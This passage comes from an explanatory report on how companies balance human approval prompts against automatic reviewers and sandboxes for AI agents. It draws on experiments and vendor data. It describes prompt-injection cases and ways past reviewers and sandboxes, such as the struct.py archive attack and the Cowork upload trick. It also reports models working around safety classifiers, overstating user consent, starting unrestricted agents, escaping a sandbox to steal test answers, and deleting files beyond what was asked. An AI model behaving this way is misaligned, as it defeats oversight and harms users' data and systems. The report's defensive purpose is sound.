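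Turan chose the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and the curve overestimates how well people catch dangerous requests. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start. The simulation gives companies a reason to ask for approval less often, but they can't use it to decide how often to ask.

### Adding a second reviewer

A company could respond to a low catch rate by requiring two people to approve, as some developers do for access to model weights. If each reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous requests and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one refuses is

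1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 25%

Adding a second independent reviewer would double the staff time, and three-quarters of the dangerous requests would still get through. It would take about fifteen independent human reviewers to match the automatic reviewer, which catches 89%.

Even the 25% is optimistic, because some requests fool nearly everyone. Suppose one dangerous request in five looks suspicious and each reviewer catches 60% of those, while the rest look routine and each reviewer catches 2%. One reviewer still catches 13.6% overall (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 2%), but adding colleagues now helps much less:

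| Reviewers | Caught if decisions are independent | Caught if some requests are harder for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 25.4% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 35.5% | 23.4% |
| 10 | 76.8% | 34.6% |

The shares in this example are hypothetical, but both experiments show the same pattern. Of the 116 commands that Anthropic's automatic reviewer allowed, the testers caught 6. They would have caught about 16 if their decisions had been unrelated to the automatic reviewer's. If all seven unwanted actions in Yan's experiment were equally hard to catch, two reviewers would block an estimated 84% of them. Using each action's own approval rate lowers the overall estimate to 80%, and the estimate for the call to the airport is only 22%.

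Reviewers also influence each other. If the second employee sees that a trusted colleague has approved a refund and always agrees, the catch rate stays at 13.6%. If each reviewer relaxes because the other is also checking, and catches half as many dangerous requests as before, the pair catches about 13.1%, slightly less than one person working alone. Hiding the first reviewer's answer until the second has decided would stop the second from copying it, but each would still know that someone else was checking.

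### Measures that may help

Only one experiment here varied the number of prompts and counted blocked actions, and it gives little support for the obvious remedy of showing fewer prompts. Yan compared asking participants about every action with two other designs. In one, a model let some harmless actions through and asked the participant about the rest, including all seven unwanted ones. In the other, participants first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

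| Design | Average prompts | Unwanted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model screens actions first | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules did worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. They also approved 24 of 56 requests for things they had earlier said the assistant should never do. They felt as much in control as people using the other designs.

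Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar when they were excluded. The experiment suggests that a company can't count on people becoming more careful merely because it asks them less often. Fewer prompts might still help in long sessions, since 18 requests in about ten minutes can't reproduce a day of answering them.

The evidence for clearer displays is more indirect. Yan's plain descriptions may partly explain why those participants did better than Anthropic's testers. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect the exact changes in an agent's code were less likely to approve several risky kinds of action without a close look, though this may be because careful people do both.

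*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tested approval prompts that also offer narrower permissions, such as searches within one project folder. Many agents offer only "allow once" or "always allow" for a whole tool, so a user who tires of approving searches ends up allowing searches of every folder. In a trial with 16 people, participants chose lasting but limited permissions on the new prompts 3.5 times as often as they chose lasting tool-wide ones on the ordinary prompts, and 15 preferred the new prompts. The main results don't show whether people got better at refusing dangerous requests, but a narrow permission limits the damage after the user stops paying attention.

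A company can also ask for approval at a few well-chosen points. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people supervise agents that made mistakes. Their software chose when to pause for a check by weighing the time the check takes against the time needed to redo work if a mistake is found late. Compared with checking only at the end, this cut the time to finish a task correctly by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. The researchers measured time lost to ordinary errors, so the result is not direct evidence about attacks.

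The rate at which Claude Code users reject plans is a reason to have people review whole plans, but an employee may approve a sensible plan before the agent opens the ticket, and the malicious note can then change what the agent does. Her approval protects the company from prompt injection only if software holds the agent to the plan, as CaMeL's interpreter does, or asks her again when the agent departs from it.

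Other proposals still need testing. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check long unbroken runs of approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends rotation, and proposes planting known errors to see whether reviewers still catch them. The support company could plant fake refund requests that never reach the refund system. It would need many of them, because an employee who catches 5 of 20 could have a true catch rate from about 9% to 49%.

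## Balancing human approval against automation

A company deciding which actions to hold for human approval has to weigh the loss a review might prevent against the cost of the review. If an action could lose the company only a few cents, it isn't worth reviewing, even if the reviewer never makes a mistake.

### The costs of asking

The reviewer's time is the easiest cost to count. At $60 an hour, 45 seconds of her attention costs $0.75, and the time she needs to get back to what she was doing adds to that.

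An approval prompt also stops the agent until someone answers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced the automatic reviewer in March 2026, explains that a developer couldn't start a large task and walk away because Claude Code kept stopping to ask for approval. If it asks at 1 a.m. and nobody answers until 9 a.m., it loses eight hours of working time.

Frequent prompts also drive people to remove the protection altogether. OpenAI saw this among users of its coding agent, Codex, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Some switched to Full Access mode, in which the computer enforces no limits on the agent. Others allowed every command that begins with "python". One user permanently approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off.

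After a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this happened most often in full access mode, with neither a sandbox nor automatic review. He said that while trying to set up a temporary folder, the model would delete the user's home folder by mistake. His explanation, quoted in Willison (2026), includes no rates, so it doesn't show how much riskier full access is.

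There is less evidence about what companies gain by asking for human approval less often. Anthropic reports that people on its business plans who use the automatic reviewer ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). But those people may already have been heavier users of agents, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software.

### When to ask

A question is worth asking when

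*h* × *L* × *c* > *k*

Here *h* is the chance that the action is harmful, *L* is the loss if it runs, *c* is the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, and *k* is the cost of asking for approval.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent requests approval to run a command on a live database. The command has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, a harmful command would cost the company $50,000, and a review costs $0.75. Without a review, the expected loss is $5.00. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful commands, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, reduces that loss by $0.68, slightly less than the review costs. A hypothetical reviewer who catches 60% reduces it by $3.00, four times the cost of the review. With these numbers, a reviewer has to catch at least 15% of harmful commands for the review to pay for itself.

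The rule can also help a company choose which actions need human approval. If one in a thousand $480 refunds is fraudulent, a reviewer who catches 60% of the fraud saves only $0.29 per refund. But suppose one in fifty is fraudulent when the money goes to a card that didn't pay for the order. Reviewing those refunds saves $5.76 each. On these made-up figures, the support company should hold refunds to a different card and let most other $480 refunds through. It would have to keep checking the fraud rate, because attackers will look for whatever it stops reviewing.

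The calculation leaves out the cost of refusing harmless actions. If *f* is the false-block rate and *B* is what a wrongly refused action would have been worth, the full cost of asking is

*k* + (1 − *h*) × *f* × *B*

In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action blocked about 6% of the actions their task required. If each wrong refusal costs $5, that adds about $0.30 to the cost of each approval request, but it is still worth asking the reviewer with the 60% catch rate.

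It is harder to put a dollar value on the reviewer's attention. If each question makes the reviewer a little less careful with the next, a question that barely passes the test probably isn't worth asking. The rule also treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $50,000 as equivalent to losing $5 for certain. That is reasonable for a large company that takes many such risks, but a small firm that the loss could bankrupt should either be willing to pay more for a review or forbid the action.

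### How Claude Code's automatic reviewer works

An automatic reviewer costs much less per question and doesn't get tired. The one in Claude Code, which Anthropic calls auto mode, handles each tool call in several steps:

1. Claude Code applies fixed rules. Reading and searching files needs no review, and neither do edits inside the project folder, which the developer can inspect and undo.
2. Other calls go to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.
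3. In the first stage, the reviewer answers only whether to block the call. Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
4. If the answer is yes, the second stage gives the model the same material and asks it to reason carefully before deciding.
5. If the reviewer still blocks the call, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way, without trying to get around the block.

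After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if it is running in a mode where it can't ask.

Companies can still require human approval for particular actions. "Deny" and "ask" rules take effect before a call reaches the automatic reviewer, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. Claude Code also suspends very broad "allow" rules, such as one for all Python programs, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review.

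The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, where most injected text arrives. In Anthropic's example, a file tells the agent to send the project's secrets to a web address "for validation". The reviewer never reads the file, but it can see that the agent is about to send secrets to an address the user didn't mention. Anthropic also tried showing the reviewer everything, which made it worse at catching actions that went too far. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it caught more of these actions but also blocked things users had plainly requested.

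A separate detector scans what the agent reads and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection. An attacker therefore has to get past the detector, fool the agent, and produce an action that looks acceptable to a reviewer that never saw the attacker's text.

The reviewer's inability to see tool results would be a problem on the support desk, because that is how tickets reach the agent. Suppose an employee types "deal with this ticket" and the agent tries to refund $60. The reviewer would see her instruction and the refund, but not whether the ticket contained a photograph of a broken machine or a note from an attacker. It would be more likely to stop an email containing another customer's record, since nothing she typed calls for sending that record.

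Checking actions against the user's request also fails if the attacker gets the user to make the request. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt included ordinary-looking setup steps and an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic has since told the reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets outside, even when the user asks. That should help, although a model still has to recognise when a command does this.

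### The reviewer's errors

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Cases tested | 10,000 real tool calls | 52 real actions | 1,000 synthetic attempts |

The second stage can only release calls that the first stage blocked, so it reduces false blocks but adds misses. For every 10,000 harmless calls, it cuts false blocks from 850 to 40. Few developers would tolerate 850, so keeping the reviewer in use means accepting the extra misses.

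An agent overreaches when it tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. In one case, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a project, and it tried to delete branches from the shared server. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated an instruction to tidy up a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

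The 17% represents only about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it excludes any that nobody noticed.

Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert attacks into records of real coding sessions. After seeing some of the successful attacks, Anthropic gave the reviewer more information, such as whether code was going to a public or private repository. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Apollo held back, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Apollo's attacks were harder to catch than ordinary mistakes and often malicious, so the 7% isn't evidence that the reviewer has improved on the 17% it missed for overreaching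 actions.

In the experiment with testers, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of dangerous commands. At that rate, it would save $4.45 of the $5.00 expected loss in the database example. Having a person check every command it allowed would save only about three cents more, because the testers refused just 6 of the 116 commands that got past it. An engineer who knows the database might do much better than the testers, but she would have to do about 26 times better to justify a $0.75 review.

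When the possible loss is smaller, it makes more sense to ask the user only about calls the automated reviewer blocks, but she could still start approving them out of habit. If one call in 10,000 is harmful and the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, she would see about forty harmless calls for each harmful one. Claude Code avoids many of these requests by letting the agent look for another approach before asking the user.

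### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex's reviewer, Auto-review, has a narrower job. Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit chosen folders and run local commands but can't reach the internet. When it needs to go beyond those limits, Auto-review, a second agent, decides whether to allow the action.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, Codex would have stopped to ask 720 times. If each user review costs $0.75 in attention, manual approval would have cost $540 instead of $2.25.

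OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, shows several differences from Claude Code:

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most calls other than file reads and edits inside the project | Requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, mostly to leave the sandbox |
| What it sees | The user's messages and the tool calls | Those, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of tool calls |
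| After repeated refusals | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Interrupts the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |

A Codex user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if company policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal.

Auto-review sees tool results, which lets it judge an action in context but can also expose it to an attacker's text. In OpenAI's tests, it blocked 99.3% of synthetic injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI added destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate fell to 90.2%, though OpenAI says most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block. Auto-review also stopped 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions, compared with 83% for Claude Code, but Anthropic used real cases, which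 may have been harder.

OpenAI measured false blocks by testing Auto-review on requests that its own users had approved. Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. People approve many things they shouldn't, so some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct refusals.

OpenAI warns that Auto-review isn't a security guarantee. Its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer also doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, so Codex can delete the only copy of an important file without a review if the file is in a folder that Codex may edit.

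### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test both products against indirect prompt injection in July 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, and ran each ten times per model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as data theft or financial fraud. Anthropic reports these success rates:

| Agent | Prompts off, no automatic reviewer | With automatic reviewer |
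|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is weak evidence of how well Claude Code's reviewer works, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it, leaving it almost nothing to stop. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded without the reviewer.

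The Codex results are a better test of a reviewer, because about 137 of 720 attacks succeeded without one and 42 succeeded with one. That drop can't be attributed entirely to Auto-review, because the runs without it used Full Access, which also turns off the sandbox.

The comparison between the companies is less certain. Anthropic paid for the test and published it to promote its own product. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, which if anything should have made the test harder for Claude. Trajectory Labs also used its own connection to the browser, so the test left out any safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. The test didn't cover the new version of Auto-review that OpenAI released shortly before Anthropic published the results.

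Ten runs of one scenario are also much less informative than ten different scenarios. If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. If repeated runs always came out the same way, the limit would be about 4%. Neither figure covers an attacker who studies the reviewer and designs an attack to get past it.

### Later attacks and newer models

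*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack that the security researcher Johann Rehberger carried out in August and says works 80% of the time. Claude Code downloads and unpacks an archive, then runs code that loads a standard Python module. Loading the module also runs struct.py, a file from the archive that contains the attacker's program. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the automatic reviewer blocked the command.

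Willison later accepted a reader's point that this isn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never follows an attacker's instructions. The victim is harmed either way, and the example shows a general weakness of reviewers that judge commands, since the command looked ordinary and the harm came from the files around it.

Other tests of Opus 5 give mixed results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, though only with auto mode on. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8.

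The LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* says that resistance to indirect injection has improved again in Anthropic's newer models. But Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a task, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorized. Such overstatements support Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from the reviewer. In fewer than 0.01% of cases, Mythos 5.1 started other agents with permission checks turned off, so the software should stop an agent from starting another with fewer restrictions than its own.

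PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, during office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor works in AI security and benefits from showing that models are vulnerable, but even a few working attacks rule out relying on the model alone.

### Sandboxes and other ways to ask less

A company can also reduce the need for human approval by limiting the harm an agent can do, for example by running it in a sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and write in its workspace, but blocks the network by default. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

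Someone has to reconfigure a sandbox whenever the agent needs access to something new, and each permission added could also let data out. Anthropic describes a flaw in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which ran in an isolated virtual machine that could contact only approved addresses. One of these was Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work. A malicious file contained instructions for Claude to upload the user's documents there using the attacker's account key. The sandbox allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token.

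More capable models may also break out of their sandboxes. Willison recounts that in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox during a cybersecurity test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. OpenAI had turned off the model's safeguards for the test, so an ordinary agent is less likely to try this. In November, Willison released tools that keep the agent outside the sandbox and run only its code inside. A proxy adds passwords and keys to approved requests, so the code can't leak them because it never has them.

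Narrower permissions can also replace many approval prompts. OpenAI advises users who see too many prompts to adjust the limits first, such as by allowing the one command that runs a project's tests instead of every Python program. But rules based on a command's name are easy to get wrong. Snowflake's Cortex agent treated "cat", which displays a file, as safe to run without approval. An attacker hid instructions in a project's documentation that led the agent to run a "cat" command containing a second command that downloaded and ran malware. Snowflake has fixed the flaw.

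Making an action reversible reduces the loss *L* in the decision rule. If the company could recover 90% of the $50,000 loss from backups, even the reviewer with the 60% catch rate would save only $0.30 per command, so asking for approval would no longer be worthwhile. Claude Cowork can give an agent a folder where it may write files but not delete them. The support company could hold each refund for a day before paying it, so that staff can cancel a suspicious one. These measures don't help with stolen data, because the theft can't be undone.

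Approving a plan replaces many small approval requests with one larger one. Answering forty requests at $0.75 each costs $30, while reading a plan for five minutes costs $5 at the same hourly rate. Approving a plan also lets a developer leave the agent to work overnight. Software still has to enforce the plan, and the saving disappears if the agent keeps departing from it and has to ask again.

| Method | Effect on the decision rule | Main weakness |
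|---|---|---|
| Automatic reviewer | Lowers *k* and may raise *c* | Misses some harmful actions, especially if an attacker studies it |
| Sandbox | Lowers *L* | Can't protect what the agent needs to reach |
| Narrower permissions | Lowers *L* | Someone has to predict what each task needs |
| Reversible actions | Lowers *L* | Can't undo a leak |
| Plan approval | Spreads *k* over many actions | Needs software that enforces the plan |

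### Disagreements about how much to automate

In their joint guidance, the cyber agencies put containment before efficiency and would accept a slower agent to limit the harm it could do. Anthropic has gone further towards automation by making its automated reviewer the default. It still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

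Simon Willison prefers sandboxes. In March 2026, he wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) that he was unconvinced by AI-based defences against injection because they don't behave the same way every time. After seeing the experiment with testers, he agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, using a malicious tool that steals all the data it can reach. He doesn't see how any automatic reviewer could catch this, since installing tools is a normal part of running tests.

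These positions partly agree, since Anthropic also tells developers to contain the agent first and describes auto mode as a layer inside a sandbox and "not a substitute for one". The disagreement is harder to resolve for actions that a sandbox has to allow. An agent that updates a live database needs access to it, and limits on files or network addresses can't be used to check whether a particular update is correct.

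Anthropic's advice to have a person approve those few actions seems right, provided the person knows the system and has time to check each request. Nobody has measured how many dangerous commands a database's own engineer would catch. A company could set an "ask" rule for changes to live systems and leave routine commands to the automatic reviewer and the sandbox. The engineer would then get a few approval requests a week instead of hundreds a day.

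### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The law will limit how far companies can automate some systems. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system safely. The article specifically requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

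Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two qualified people must separately confirm each identification before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control.

For other high-risk systems, a company could combine an automatic reviewer with human monitoring and a stop button. An approval button alone might not be enough, because a person who approves nearly everything without reading it does little to oversee the system. Regulators and courts will have to decide how much evidence they expect that reviewers are paying attention.

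These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. A support agent that issues refunds probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but the recruiter's system in David C's example, which scores job applicants' CVs, almost certainly is.
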